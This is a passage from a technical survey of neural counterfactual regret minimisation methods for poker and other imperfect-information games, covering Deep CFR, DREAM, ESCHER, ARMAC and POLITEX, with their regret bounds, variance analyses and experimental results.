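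The memory has a fixed size, which was 40 million entries per player in the flop hold'em experiments. Once it is full, the algorithm uses reservoir sampling. It keeps the $n$-th sample with probability equal to the memory's capacity divided by $n$, and each sample it keeps overwrites a random entry. Every sample collected so far therefore has the same chance of being in the memory.

After the traversals, Deep CFR trains a new value network for the traverser, starting from random weights. The network minimises

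$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(I,\,t,\,\tilde r)}\Bigl[\,t\sum_a\bigl(\tilde r(a)-V(I,a\mid\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where the average runs over stored samples, $\tilde r$ holds the sampled advantages and $t$ is the iteration they came from. Weighting by $t$ imitates linear CFR, a variant that counts later iterations more heavily. In tabular form it converges up to a hundred times faster than plain CFR in some large games, according to Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*.

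The traversals also collect data for the average strategy. Whenever the opponent moves, the algorithm stores the opponent's current mixture in a separate memory. Because the traversal follows the opponent's strategy, each mixture enters the memory about as often as that strategy reaches the information set, which is the weighting the average strategy needs. After the last iteration, a second network learns to imitate the stored mixtures, and its output is Deep CFR's final strategy.

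### Why the network can stand in for accumulated regret

Regret matching uses accumulated counterfactual regrets, while the network predicts an average of sampled advantages. The two are proportional because of how external sampling collects the data. If we leave the weights $t$ aside, a traversal reaches information set $I$ with probability $\pi_{-i}^t(I)$, the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. A counterfactual regret is an advantage multiplied by this same probability. The table gives an example with two actions and two iterations.

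| Iteration | Probability of reaching $I$ | Advantages (call, raise) | Counterfactual regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | (1, −0.5) | (0.6, −0.3) |
| 2 | 0.2 | (−2, 3) | (−0.4, 0.6) |
| Total | 0.8 | | (0.2, 0.3) |

Three quarters of the samples for $I$ come from the first iteration, so the average advantage is 0.25 for calling and 0.375 for raising. Each is the accumulated regret divided by 0.8. In general,

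$$V(I,a)\approx\frac{\sum_t r_t(I,a)}{\sum_t\pi_{-i}^t(I)},$$

with $r_t(I,a)$ the counterfactual regret in iteration $t$. The denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels in regret matching. The player calls 40% of the time and raises 60%, just as it would with exact totals.

Dividing by the reach probability also makes the target easier to learn. Counterfactual regrets deep in the tree can be many orders of magnitude smaller than those near the start, and networks fit targets of such different sizes badly, whereas advantages stay on the scale of the payoffs. Individual samples are noisy because each depends on one draw of the cards and the opponent's actions, but training with squared error fits the network to their mean, and external sampling adds no large importance weights.

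The data also cover much more of the game than data from ordinary self-play, because the traverser tries actions its current strategy would never choose. Positions the opponent rarely allows still get few samples, but counterfactual regrets there are small for the same reason, so errors matter less.

### The theorem and its floor

Let $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ bound the excess loss in every iteration, which is the gap between the network's mean squared error on the memory and the lowest error that any function could reach. (The lowest possible error is above zero because the samples are noisy.) Brown and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes sufficiently large value memories. It bounds player $i$'s regret after $T$ iterations, with probability $1-\rho$, by

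$$R_T\le\Bigl(1+\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt{\rho K}}\Bigr)\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|\,T}\;+\;4T\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|\,\Delta\,\epsilon_{\mathcal L}} .$$

The first term is the tabular CFR bound, multiplied by a factor for sampling that approaches one as the number of traversals $K$ grows. The second grows in proportion to $T$. Dividing by $T$ gives the corollary: as $T\to\infty$, the average regret is at most

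$$4\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|\,\Delta\,\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$$

with high probability. This is the same kind of floor that a constant bias produces in regression CFR.

For a game with a billion information sets, three actions and payoffs scaled so that $\Delta=1$, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 requires $\sqrt{3\,\epsilon_{\mathcal L}}$ to be at most $2.5\times10^{-12}$. The excess loss can then be at most about $2\times10^{-24}$, which corresponds to a typical error of about $10^{-12}$ in each prediction. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so no network trained in the usual way could get close to this accuracy.

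The tabular bound has the same factor for the size of the game and guarantees 0.01 only after about $3\times10^{22}$ iterations. It does tend to zero as iterations increase, whereas the floor in Deep CFR's bound stays the same.

The units in the published formula are also inconsistent. Doubling all payoffs should double the regret, but it doubles $\Delta$ and quadruples a squared loss, so the printed floor rises by a factor of 2.8. The argument for regression CFR gives a floor proportional to the square root of the prediction error, and therefore to the fourth root of the squared loss. If $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ stands for an unsquared error, the units are consistent, and the squared loss needed in the example falls to about $4\times10^{-48}$.

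The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for any particular poker strategy. It is more useful for describing how the algorithm behaves. Too few traversals should slow convergence without changing where it ends, while a badly fitted network should stop it early. Brown and colleagues' experiments bear on both predictions.

### The baseline: neural fictitious self-play

In 2019, the main deep learning alternative to Deep CFR was neural fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and Silver (2016) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. In fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. This is not a no-regret rule, but the average strategies still converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

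Heinrich and Silver's agent has two networks. One learns an approximate best response by Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the return of each action. The other imitates the agent's past best responses to approximate its average strategy. During training, the agent plays the average strategy 90% of the time and the best response 10% of the time.

In Leduc hold'em this brought exploitability down to 0.06, while a plain deep Q-learning agent did not approach an equilibrium, even when Heinrich and Silver averaged its behaviour over time. In limit hold'em, the agent trained with this method lost 14, 17 and 52 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand to the top three programs of the 2014 computer poker competition. Expert humans typically win 40 to 60 thousandths of a big blind per hand in online high-stakes games.

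### Results in poker

Brown and colleagues measured exploitability in flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round, when three public cards are on the table. The game has over a billion information sets, but their value network had only 98,948 parameters. Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, compared with 47 for neural fictitious self-play, and needed far fewer samples.

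Full limit hold'em has about ten trillion decision points if suits that play identically count as one, so Brown and colleagues could not compute exploitability. Instead, they had Deep CFR play matches against neural fictitious self-play and three strategies that tabular CFR had computed on abstractions of different sizes. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game, each with a margin of error of 2.

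| Opponent | Deep CFR | Neural fictitious self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Neural fictitious self-play | +43 | |
| Abstraction with 3.3 × 10^6 groups | +6 | −40 |
| Abstraction with 3.3 × 10^7 groups | −6 | −49 |
| Abstraction with 3.3 × 10^8 groups | −11 | −55 |

Brown and colleagues describe this as superhuman play, which is plausible because abstraction-based programs had been beating expert humans at limit hold'em since 2008. A tabular computation had essentially solved the game in 2015, so stronger play was already available. Deep CFR's achievement was to come close to the performance of large abstractions without decades of work on how to group poker hands. Match results are also weak evidence of how much a perfect opponent could win.

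### Taking the algorithm apart

The ablations in flop hold'em fit the two terms of the theorem well. With fewer traversals per iteration, Deep CFR converged more slowly but to the same exploitability. With fewer gradient steps per iteration, it improved at the same speed at first but levelled off at a higher exploitability, as expected with a larger excess loss. Increasing the network size lowered the final exploitability up to a point. Removing the linear weighting slowed convergence but hardly changed the final exploitability.

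Fine-tuning the previous network instead of training from scratch raised the final exploitability by about 50%. Initial weights don't appear in the theorem, but they can affect the loss the network reaches. A network fitted to earlier regrets may stay near a solution that no longer suits the data, and this interference is one of the drawbacks of sharing weights. The best choice seems to depend on the setting, since Steinberger trained his Leduc hold'em networks from earlier weights without obvious harm.

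Playing uniformly when all predictions were negative, instead of choosing the action with the highest prediction, also raised final exploitability by about 50%. With exact regrets the uniform rule is harmless, because any mixture of actions will do when no total is positive. But suppose the true values are 0.01, −3 and −5 and the network outputs −0.01, −3 and −5. Because of an error of only 0.02, the uniform rule plays the two much worse actions two thirds of the time, while choosing the highest prediction still picks the right one.

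Brown and colleagues also replaced the reservoir with a sliding window of the most recent samples. Exploitability stopped improving once the window was full. The network was then averaging regrets over only recent iterations, but the no-regret guarantee covers all iterations, which is why the theorem requires large memories. Heinrich and Silver had earlier found that their agent diverged when they stored past best responses in a sliding window.

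Adding more stabilisers does not always improve results. El Jaafari (2025), in *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, tested delayed copies of networks, forced random exploration and other stabilisers on a related algorithm. In Leduc hold'em, exploitability was 0.370 for the basic version, 0.338 with all the stabilisers and 0.239 with the best selection of them. In three-card Kuhn poker, using all of them was worse than using none. Both games are tiny, and picking the best combination after seeing the results overstates its advantage.

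### Dropping the average-strategy network

Deep CFR uses value networks to approximate regrets and a strategy network to approximate the average of the resulting strategies. Steinberger's Single Deep CFR removes the second approximation by saving every value network. At the start of each game, it samples one of these networks with probability proportional to the number of the iteration that produced it, then follows that network's strategy until the game ends.

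This works for the same reason as tossing a coin between two complete strategies. A strategy that rarely reaches an information set will rarely be the one in use there, so each strategy gets the right weight at every information set. Steinberger proves that the method exactly reproduces linear CFR's average strategy if the value networks are exact. Deep CFR has no such guarantee even with perfect networks, because a finite number of traversals can miss an information set and a finite memory cannot store all the proportions exactly.

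The saved networks take up little storage. A network of this size takes less than 400 kilobytes, so 25,000 of them fit in 10 gigabytes, and Deep CFR usually runs for a few hundred iterations. In Steinberger's largest experiment, the saved networks took 120 megabytes, compared with about 25 gigabytes of working memory for each player's strategy samples. Choosing an action takes the same amount of computation as before. Computing the exact probabilities at one information set is slower, because it requires evaluating every saved network at each of the player's earlier decisions. This takes a few seconds in poker.

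Steinberger gave Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR the same value networks, so they differed only in how they formed the average strategy. Single Deep CFR was less exploitable in Leduc hold'em, even though the networks had more parameters than the game has states. The gap was smaller in a larger variant with twelve ranks. He then played the two against each other in a harder version of flop hold'em that reveals five public cards at once. Single Deep CFR won clearly throughout training, and its margin was widest before the strategy memory filled up.

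The strategy network's errors grew with depth, as one would expect of a network trained on few samples from late in the game. Summed over actions, its probabilities differed from the exact average by 0.012 at the first decision and by 0.175 after five actions. Saving only a random subset of the value networks does not work as well as saving them all. In Leduc hold'em, it made exploitability level off and oscillate even with 1,000 networks. Steinberger also points out that his theory shows a closer match to linear CFR, which does not by itself guarantee a less exploitable strategy.

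### Clipping and discounting without a table

The newest tabular variants converge faster than linear CFR. They reset negative regret totals to zero, as regret matching plus does in the 2014 variant CFR+, and shrink old totals before adding new regrets, as discounted CFR does. Predictive variants also choose the next strategy as if the latest regrets were about to occur again.

Deep CFR's memory of sampled regrets cannot reproduce the resets in CFR+, which sets negative totals to zero. Suppose an action has a regret of −5 in one iteration and +1 in the next. Plain CFR's total is −4, twice the average of the two samples, and linear CFR's total is proportional to a weighted average. CFR+ resets the −5 to 0 and ends with +1. No fixed weighting of the stored samples gives the CFR+ total in general, because each reset depends on the running total at the time.

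Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, therefore let the previous network carry the history, as Morrill did with his bootstrapped regression trees. They empty the advantage memory at the start of every iteration and train the new network $V_t$ towards the target

$$\max\bigl(V_{t-1}(I,a),0\bigr)\,\frac{(t-1)^\alpha}{(t-1)^\alpha+1}+\bar r(I,a),$$

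where $\bar r$ is a freshly sampled advantage. With $\alpha=2$, the discount keeps half of the old total in the second iteration, 80% in the third and 99% by the eleventh. The predictive version trains an additional network on the newest advantages and adds its output to the total before regret matching.

Like *DREAM* (2020), by Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, Xu and colleagues' algorithms sample single games, and they use the same method for reducing variance. They also add up advantages instead of counterfactual regrets. In the two-iteration example above, the advantages add up to −1 for calling and 2.5 for raising, so the player would always raise, while CFR calls 40% of the time. Emptying the memory removes the frequencies that gave the likelier iteration more weight. Xu and colleagues describe the result as a weighted form of CFR. Their theorems establish the average value of the networks'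 targets but do not bound the regret, so Deep CFR's guarantee does not carry over.

In tests on eight small games, with four runs each of ten million sampled games, the new algorithms usually converged faster than DREAM and a version of Deep CFR that samples single games. In flop hold'em, Xu and colleagues played 20,000 hands against each of five rule-based opponents, which ranged from cautious to aggressive. The discounted version won 11.6 chips per hand on average and the predictive version won 11.3, while DREAM lost 2.0 and Deep CFR lost 7.8. The big blind was 100 chips, and professionals regard five chips per hand as a large difference in skill. Rule-based players are easy to exploit, however, so a high score against them does not show that a strategy is close to equilibrium.

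Their ablations support the design. The predictive version did worse when trained on counterfactual regrets instead of advantages, and the gap grew in larger games. It also did worse with plain or linear CFR, or without the variance reduction. The comparison with older methods is less even, because Xu and colleagues searched for the discount settings that gave their own algorithms the lowest exploitability but took most settings for the others from an earlier reproduction study.

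### Trees in place of networks

Deep CFR's regret bound does not require the function approximator to be a neural network. Because Deep CFR trains a new model on a fixed dataset in every iteration, it can use any supervised learning method, including those that cannot continue from old weights. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient-boosted trees in Deep CFR. These are long sequences of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. They often outperform neural networks on data that come as rows of distinct features, such as cards and betting histories.

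With matched amounts of training data, the trees reached lower exploitability than Deep CFR's networks in Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, liar's dice and a four-card goofspiel. In Leduc hold'em, training a separate small model for each betting sequence lowered exploitability further. Separate models cannot interfere with one another, but they make the method more like a lookup table, and the number of betting sequences grows quickly in larger games.

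Milec and colleagues tested generalisation directly by removing certain card combinations from the Leduc training data. Every method they tried got worse, but the separate models still did much better than Deep CFR overall. When the missing combination was two queens, the separate models' results varied widely between runs, and Deep CFR failed to learn a sensible strategy.

They also played the trees against Single Deep CFR in the five-card version of flop hold'em, which by their count has about eight billion information sets per player. The trees won by about 0.1 big blinds per hand, in matches of two million hands between independently trained agents. The trees took about 15 times as long to train as the network on the same amount of data, and 1.5 times as long when their data was cut to a quarter.

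To check whether network size explained the result, Milec and colleagues trained smaller and larger networks. Those with 30,000 and 418,000 parameters both did worse than the standard one with 111,000, so changing the size alone didn't help. But the paper reports only three runs per size, and a larger network may need more gradient steps to reach a low loss, so a network trained for longer might still catch up with the trees.

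## DREAM and ESCHER: learning from single games

Deep CFR tries every action of the player it is updating, so it has to return to the same position, with the same hidden cards, after each one. This requires a simulator that can restore any position exactly. An agent playing on someone else's poker server has no such simulator and sees only the outcome of the action it chose.

Even with a simulator, trying every action takes too much computation in long games. Three actions at each of ten decisions give 59,049 lines of play. Stratego is a board game in which players cannot see what the opponent's pieces are. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) estimates that external sampling would visit more than 10^200 information sets per iteration in Stratego, while a single game visits at most 4,000.

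DREAM and ESCHER are neural versions of CFR that learn from single games. The difficulty with this approach is noise from the importance weights of outcome sampling.

### The weight on a single game

In outcome sampling, the player being updated follows a sampling policy $b$ and the opponent plays its current strategy. Suppose the game passes through information set $I$, the player takes action $a$ there, and the game ends at $z$. The estimated counterfactual value of $a$ is

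$$\hat v(I,a)=\frac{1}{\pi_i^{b}(I)}\cdot\frac{\pi_i^{\sigma}(z[I]a,z)}{\pi_i^{b}(z[I],z)}\;u_i(z),$$

and the estimate for every other action is zero. All the probabilities here are of the player's own moves, since those of chance and the opponent cancel. The first factor, the reach weight, corrects for how rarely $b$ leads to $I$. The second corrects for the difference between $b$ and the current strategy $\sigma$ from $I$ onwards.

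If a player makes ten moves and samples uniformly from three actions each time, any particular sequence of moves has probability $1/3^{10}=1/59{,}049$. At the last decision the numerator is 1, so a payoff of one chip counts as 59,049 chips. If that sequence always pays one chip, the estimate is 59,049 in one game out of 59,049 and zero in the rest. The estimate is correct on average, but its standard deviation is 243 chips, and each additional decision triples the variance.

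In a table these errors average out, and the standard deviation of the average is $243/\sqrt n$ after $n$ games. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 590 million games, and it keeps falling toward zero with more games.

A network trained with squared error adjusts its weights in proportion to its error on each sample. If it currently predicts about zero, a target of 59,049 changes the network's weights about 59,049 times as much as a target of 1, which also shifts its predictions for other information sets. Capping the importance weights makes training stable but introduces bias, because the average is correct only if the rare large samples keep their full size. With a cap of 1,000, the average estimate in the example falls from 1 to 0.017. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains on replayed games, caps its importance weights anyway, because the gradients diverged without the cap in the game Battleship.

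Limited memory adds to the problem. In *Model-Free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning*, Liu, Li and Togelius (2020) recall the standard result that, in a linear model with $p$ parameters and $m$ samples, target noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives the predictions a variance of $p\sigma^2/m$. For 100,000 parameters and 40 million samples, roughly the sizes Deep CFR used in flop hold'em, noise as strong as in the example would give a standard deviation of 12 around a true value of 1. A neural network is not a linear model, and most positions are less extreme. But the memory has a fixed size, so playing more games does not remove this error the way it does in a table.

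### DREAM's learned baseline

DREAM reduces the noise with a baseline, a guess at the value of each action that the algorithm makes before looking at the outcome. A network $Q(h,a)$ supplies the guess. Its input $h$ is the full position, including both players' private cards. That is legitimate because only the training procedure uses $Q$, never the player. Suppose the player reaches position $h$, chooses action $a$ with sampling probability $\xi(a)$ and ends up in $h'$. DREAM's value estimate is

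$$\tilde v(h,a)=Q(h,a)+\frac{\tilde v(h')-Q(h,a)}{\xi(a)}$$

for the action played and simply $Q(h,a)$ for the others. (The formula in *DREAM* has a minus sign in place of the plus, which is a misprint.)

If an action is worth 4, the baseline is 3 and the sampling probability is one third, the estimate is 6 when the player takes the action and 3 otherwise. The average is 4 and the variance is 2. Without the baseline, the estimate would be 12 or 0, with a variance of 32. *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) showed for tabular CFR that a bad baseline increases the variance but never biases the estimate, and that a perfect one removes the variance. In its experiments, baselines cut the variance by three orders of magnitude and sped up convergence tenfold.

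DREAM still divides by $\xi(a)$ at every step back from the end of the game, so errors in $Q$ still grow along the way. It also keeps the reach weight but moves it into the training loss, where a sample from information set $I$ has weight $1/\pi_i^{\xi}(I)$. In the uniform example, a sample from the tenth decision would count 19,683 times as much as one from the first. DREAM needs these weights because its sampling policy mostly follows the current strategy, with some uniform exploration, so the player visits $I$ often in some iterations and rarely in others. Without the weights, the network's average would favour the iterations with many visits.

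DREAM's regret bound reflects this. If $d$ is the largest number of decisions a player faces in one game and $\varepsilon$ is the share of uniform exploration, then with probability $1-p$ the average regret is at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt T}\Bigl(|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|}+2\Bigl(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}\Bigr)^{d}\sqrt{2\log(1/p)}\Bigr),$$

plus a floor for network error like Deep CFR's. With three actions, ten decisions and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the factor $(|A|/\varepsilon)^d$ is about 60 million. The quality of the baseline does not appear in the bound, although it matters a great deal in practice.

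In Leduc hold'em, *DREAM* matched Single Deep CFR, which uses a simulator, when both visited about the same number of positions. It needed about a hundredth as many samples as neural fictitious self-play. A version of Single Deep CFR that sampled single games without a baseline did poorly. But poker games are short, and the weights grow exponentially with the length of the game.

### ESCHER's estimator

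McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, removed both kinds of weight. Their algorithm also learns the value of full positions, but uses it as the estimate itself instead of as a baseline. Write $q(h,a)$ for the expected payoff of action $a$ in position $h$ under the current strategies, and $v(h)$ for the average of $q(h,a)$ under the player's mixture. When a game passes through position $h$ in information set $I$, the estimated regret of every action there is

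$$\hat r(I,a)=q(h,a)-v(h).$$

The final result of the game does not enter the formula, so there is nothing to divide by the probability of the later moves.

The updating player samples from a policy $b$ that never changes, and the opponent plays its current strategy. The probability of reaching $h$ is then $\pi_i^{b}(h)\,\pi_{-i}(h)$. A player who remembers its own moves has made the same ones in every position of $I$, so the first factor is the same for all of them. Call it $w(I)$. The expected estimate is

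$$\mathbb E[\hat r(I,a)]=\sum_{h\in I}w(I)\,\pi_{-i}(h)\bigl(q(h,a)-v(h)\bigr)=w(I)\,r(I,a),$$

where $r(I,a)$ is the exact counterfactual regret. Since $w(I)$ is the same in every iteration, it multiplies the accumulated regrets of all actions at $I$ equally and cancels in regret matching.

The two-iteration example from Deep CFR shows why $b$ must stay fixed. The counterfactual regrets for calling and raising were (0.6, −0.3) in the first iteration and (−0.4, 0.6) in the second, so the player called 40% of the time. If $w(I)=0.1$ in both iterations, the weighted totals are (0.02, 0.03), which give the same strategy. If $w(I)$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 between the iterations, the totals are (−0.06, 0.15) and the player always raises.

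### The bound and its hidden constants

McAleer and colleagues prove that the regret of the tabular algorithm with exact values grows like $\sqrt T$ with high probability, as long as $b$ gives every action a positive probability. Written out, the bound is

$$R_T\le\frac{2D\,|A|\,|\mathcal I_i|}{\min_I w(I)}\sqrt{2\log\frac{|A|\,|\mathcal I_i|}{p}}\;\sqrt T$$

with probability $1-p$, where $D$ is the range of payoffs. The short form of the theorem hides the size of the game and the factor $1/\min_I w(I)$. In the example with three actions and ten decisions, uniform sampling reaches the last decision with $w(I)=1/19{,}683$. The weights have disappeared from the samples, but they return as a constant in the bound. A constant that large raises the number of iterations needed for a given average regret by its square, nearly 400 million.

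In a large game the values come from a network. Suppose each estimated regret is off by at most $\epsilon$. The estimator can repeat the same error in every iteration, so the extra regret can add up to $T\,|\mathcal I_i|\,\epsilon$ over $T$ iterations, and the average regret then levels off at $|\mathcal I_i|\,\epsilon$. The ESCHER paper's appendix instead gives the total extra regret as $|\mathcal I_i|\,\epsilon$, which would vanish from the average as $T$ grows. The floor is linear in the error, whereas Deep CFR's is proportional to a square root. It doesn't include the errors of the second network, which ESCHER needs to store the accumulated regrets.

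### Variance and matches

McAleer and colleagues measured the variance of the estimated regrets over the first five iterations of training. They also tested two hybrids, each restoring one feature of DREAM that ESCHER removes.

| Game | ESCHER | ESCHER with DREAM's baseline step | ESCHER with reach weights | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.26 | 41 | 1.4 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 |
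| Dark hex, 4×4 board | 0.18 | 130 | 3.1 × 10^8 | 2.8 × 10^8 |
| Dark hex, 5×5 board | 0.13 | 330 | 2.0 × 10^5 | 5.3 × 10^8 |

In these games the players cannot see all of the opponent's moves. The reach weights account for most of the difference, and both hybrids also played worse than ESCHER. Low variance does not guarantee accuracy, since a value network that gave the same output everywhere would have zero variance but the player would learn nothing from it.

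Tabular experiments with exact values support the idea that noise is mainly a problem for networks. In Leduc hold'em, Battleship and liar's dice, ESCHER's variance was orders of magnitude lower than that of DREAM and plain outcome sampling, but its exploitability was similar.

McAleer and colleagues compared the neural-network versions of the algorithms in matches. ESCHER did about as well as DREAM and neural fictitious self-play in phantom tic-tac-toe and beat both in dark hex on a 5×5 board. In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, it won over 90% of its games against each.

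The dark chess result is weaker than it looks. DREAM and neural fictitious self-play did no better than a player who moves at random. All the networks received only the current observation, not the game's history, and McAleer and colleagues themselves say that none of the algorithms could be expected to learn a strong strategy this way. DREAM also trained on 500 batches per iteration instead of 4,000, to avoid running out of memory. The matches show that ESCHER learned something, but not how close it came to an equilibrium. ESCHER did poorly in a later comparison that measured exact exploitability.

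### What a fixed policy misses

ESCHER's sampling policy chooses uniformly among the legal actions throughout training. In poker, a player who folds a third of the time at every decision reaches a tenth decision in only 2.6% of games. The positions that arise between strong players usually follow long sequences of sensible moves, which a uniform player rarely plays. The data do not shift towards those positions as the strategies improve.

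Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *Local and adaptive mirror descents in extensive-form games*, put a number on the coverage of a fixed policy $b$:

$$\kappa(b)=\max_{\sigma}\sum_{I,a}\frac{\pi_i^{\sigma}(I,a)}{\pi_i^{b}(I,a)},$$

where $\pi_i(I,a)$ is the probability of the player's own moves up to and including $a$. Estimating payoffs from games sampled with $b$ adds a term of order $\sqrt{\kappa(b)\,T}$ to their regret bound. The best choice is the balanced policy, which picks each action in proportion to the number of actions in the part of the game that follows, counting the action itself. Its $\kappa$ is the player's total number of actions.

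In a game with ten decisions in a row and three actions at each, two of which end the game, the balanced policy has $\kappa=30$. The uniform policy has $\kappa=3+3^2+\dots+3^{10}=88{,}572$, which makes the extra term 54 times as large. But the balanced policy takes a lot of computation in a large game, and Fiegel and colleagues doubt that branch size is the right basis for sampling once a network generalises between positions. They suggest occasionally restarting the algorithm with the current average strategy as the new sampling policy.

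ESCHER trains its value network on separate games in which both players follow their current strategies with about 1% random moves, but uses it to evaluate positions from games in which one player moves uniformly at random. Many of those positions are very rare in the training data, so the network's errors are likely to be largest there. Xu and colleagues returned to DREAM's baseline for their algorithms because ESCHER needs accurate values, which take long to train.

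### ARMAC and Neural ReCFR-B

Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020), in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, had already avoided importance weights without a fixed policy. Their algorithm, ARMAC, stores past strategies instead of past data. In each training round, the updating player explores with a single policy against opponents drawn at random from all earlier rounds. A learned value function estimates the regrets for the round that the opponent comes from. The exploring player's chance of reaching an information set is the same against every opponent, so it cancels, and the exploration policy can change from round to round. However, errors in the value function introduce bias.

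In Leduc hold'em, goofspiel and liar's dice, ARMAC came much closer to equilibrium than an outcome-sampling version of regression CFR, even though that version had a learned baseline. Gruslys and colleagues also trained ARMAC for 18 days on no-limit hold'em restricted to four actions. An exploiter that could use all four actions lost 519 chips per hand to it, but a simpler one that could only fold or call won 46 chips per hand.

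Neural ReCFR-B, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, stops accumulating regrets altogether. It learns what each action is worth against the opponent's average strategy, much as Q-learning would, and then sets a reference value $v$ for the information set such that

$$\sum_a\max\bigl(u(a)-v,\,0\bigr)^2=\beta .$$

Regret matching on the differences $u(a)-v$ gives the next strategy. If two actions are worth 4 and 2, then $\beta=10$ gives $v=1$, and the player chooses the better action 75% of the time. With $\beta=1$, $v$ is 3 and the player always chooses the better action. As training goes on, $\beta$ shrinks, and at zero the method becomes fictitious play. Liu and colleagues prove that the tabular version converges at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The training targets are less noisy because they describe only the current average strategy, not a sum over all past strategies.

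In flop hold'em, Neural ReCFR-B reached an exploitability of 50.5 thousandths of a big blind per game. Deep CFR, which uses a simulator, reached 47.0 after visiting far fewer positions, but its exploitability rose to 73.0 with further training. Liu and colleagues' implementation of DREAM never got below 100, which they attribute to the remaining noise in its targets.

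## Policy gradients as regret minimisers: POLITEX, NeuRD and QFR

Regression CFR, Deep CFR and their successors learn regrets and then turn them into a strategy, whereas most deep reinforcement learning trains the policy directly. A policy gradient method estimates how much better each action is than the policy's average and adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. This needs only sampled play and works in very large single-agent tasks. But it has no regret guarantee, and in games the plain version can fail even when the policy is stored as a table. Fairly small changes to the update fix the tabular case, and the argument for them is simplest with one agent.

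### A Hedge learner at every state

Take an MDP with episodes of $H$ steps. Let $Q^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The performance-difference lemma writes the gap between the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and $\pi$ in terms of these action values:

$$V^{*}(s_1)-V^{\pi}(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s_h\sim\pi^*}\bigl\langle Q^{\pi}_h(s_h,\cdot),\;\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_h)-\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\bigr\rangle .$$

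The states $s_h$ are those that the optimal policy visits, while the action values belong to $\pi$. The proof replaces $\pi$ with $\pi^*$ one step at a time, starting with the first. Each replacement changes a single decision, in states reached by following $\pi^*$, and the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards in either case. The gain from each replacement is one term of the sum.

Suppose going left from the start ends the episode with a reward of 0.3, and going right leads to a second state where "up" gives a reward of 1 and "down" gives 0. The current policy goes right half the time and then chooses up 20% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.25, while the optimal policy's is 1. Under the current policy, going right is worth 0.2, which is 0.05 less than the policy's average at the start. In the second state, going up is worth 0.8 more than the policy's average there. The two terms, −0.05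 and 0.8, add up to 0.75, the gap between the two policies' expected rewards.

Now let the policy change from one episode to the next and add up the gaps over $K$ episodes. At any one state, the sum is the regret of a learner whose payoff for each action is that action's current value. So the agent can run Hedge at every state, with action values as payoffs. These payoffs drift, because the value of going right depends on what the agent currently does in the second state, but Hedge's guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs. The lemma weights the states by how often the optimal policy visits them, and those weights stay the same throughout. With exact action values the total regret is at most

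$$H^2\sqrt{\tfrac12 K\log|A|}\,,$$

whatever the number of states. For 20 steps and 10 actions, the average shortfall drops below one point after about 184,000 rounds.

CFR splits regret in much the same way, with one learner per information set. The hard part for a single agent is estimating the action values, including those in states it rarely visits.

### POLITEX

Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), in *POLITEX*, turned this reduction, which Even-Dar and co-authors had proposed in 2009 for tables, into an algorithm with function approximation. POLITEX works in phases of $\tau$ steps. In each phase it follows a fixed policy and fits an estimate $\hat Q_i$ of that policy's action values. The next policy is a softmax over the sum of all estimates so far:

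$$\pi_{i+1}(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\eta\sum_{j\le i}\hat Q_j(s,a)\Bigr).$$

The paper uses costs instead of rewards, so its formula has a minus sign. Ordinary policy iteration acts only on the latest estimate. POLITEX sums the estimates, which averages out their noise and makes the policy at each state identical to Hedge. It has no exploration bonus or confidence intervals.

The analysis concerns tasks that go on forever, where regret over $T$ steps compares the agent's total cost with that of a reference policy. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues assume that the value estimates are off by at most $\varepsilon_0$ plus a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt\tau$. The sampling errors then cost about $T/\sqrt\tau$ in total. Hedge updates only once per phase, $T/\tau$ times in all, and its regret counts $\tau$ times over, which gives about $\sqrt{T\tau}$. Longer phases reduce the one and increase the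 other. Setting $\tau=\sqrt T$ balances them, and the regret is at most of order

$$T^{3/4}+2\varepsilon_0T .$$

For 100 million steps this means 10,000 phases of 10,000 steps, and the $T^{3/4}$ term averages 0.01 per step before constants. The other term is the familiar floor from approximation error. With costs between 0 and 1, value estimates with an irreducible error of 0.05 allow an average shortfall of 0.1 per step, however long the algorithm runs. Unlike Deep CFR's, this floor does not grow with the number of situations, because the lemma weights the errors by visit frequencies that sum to one.

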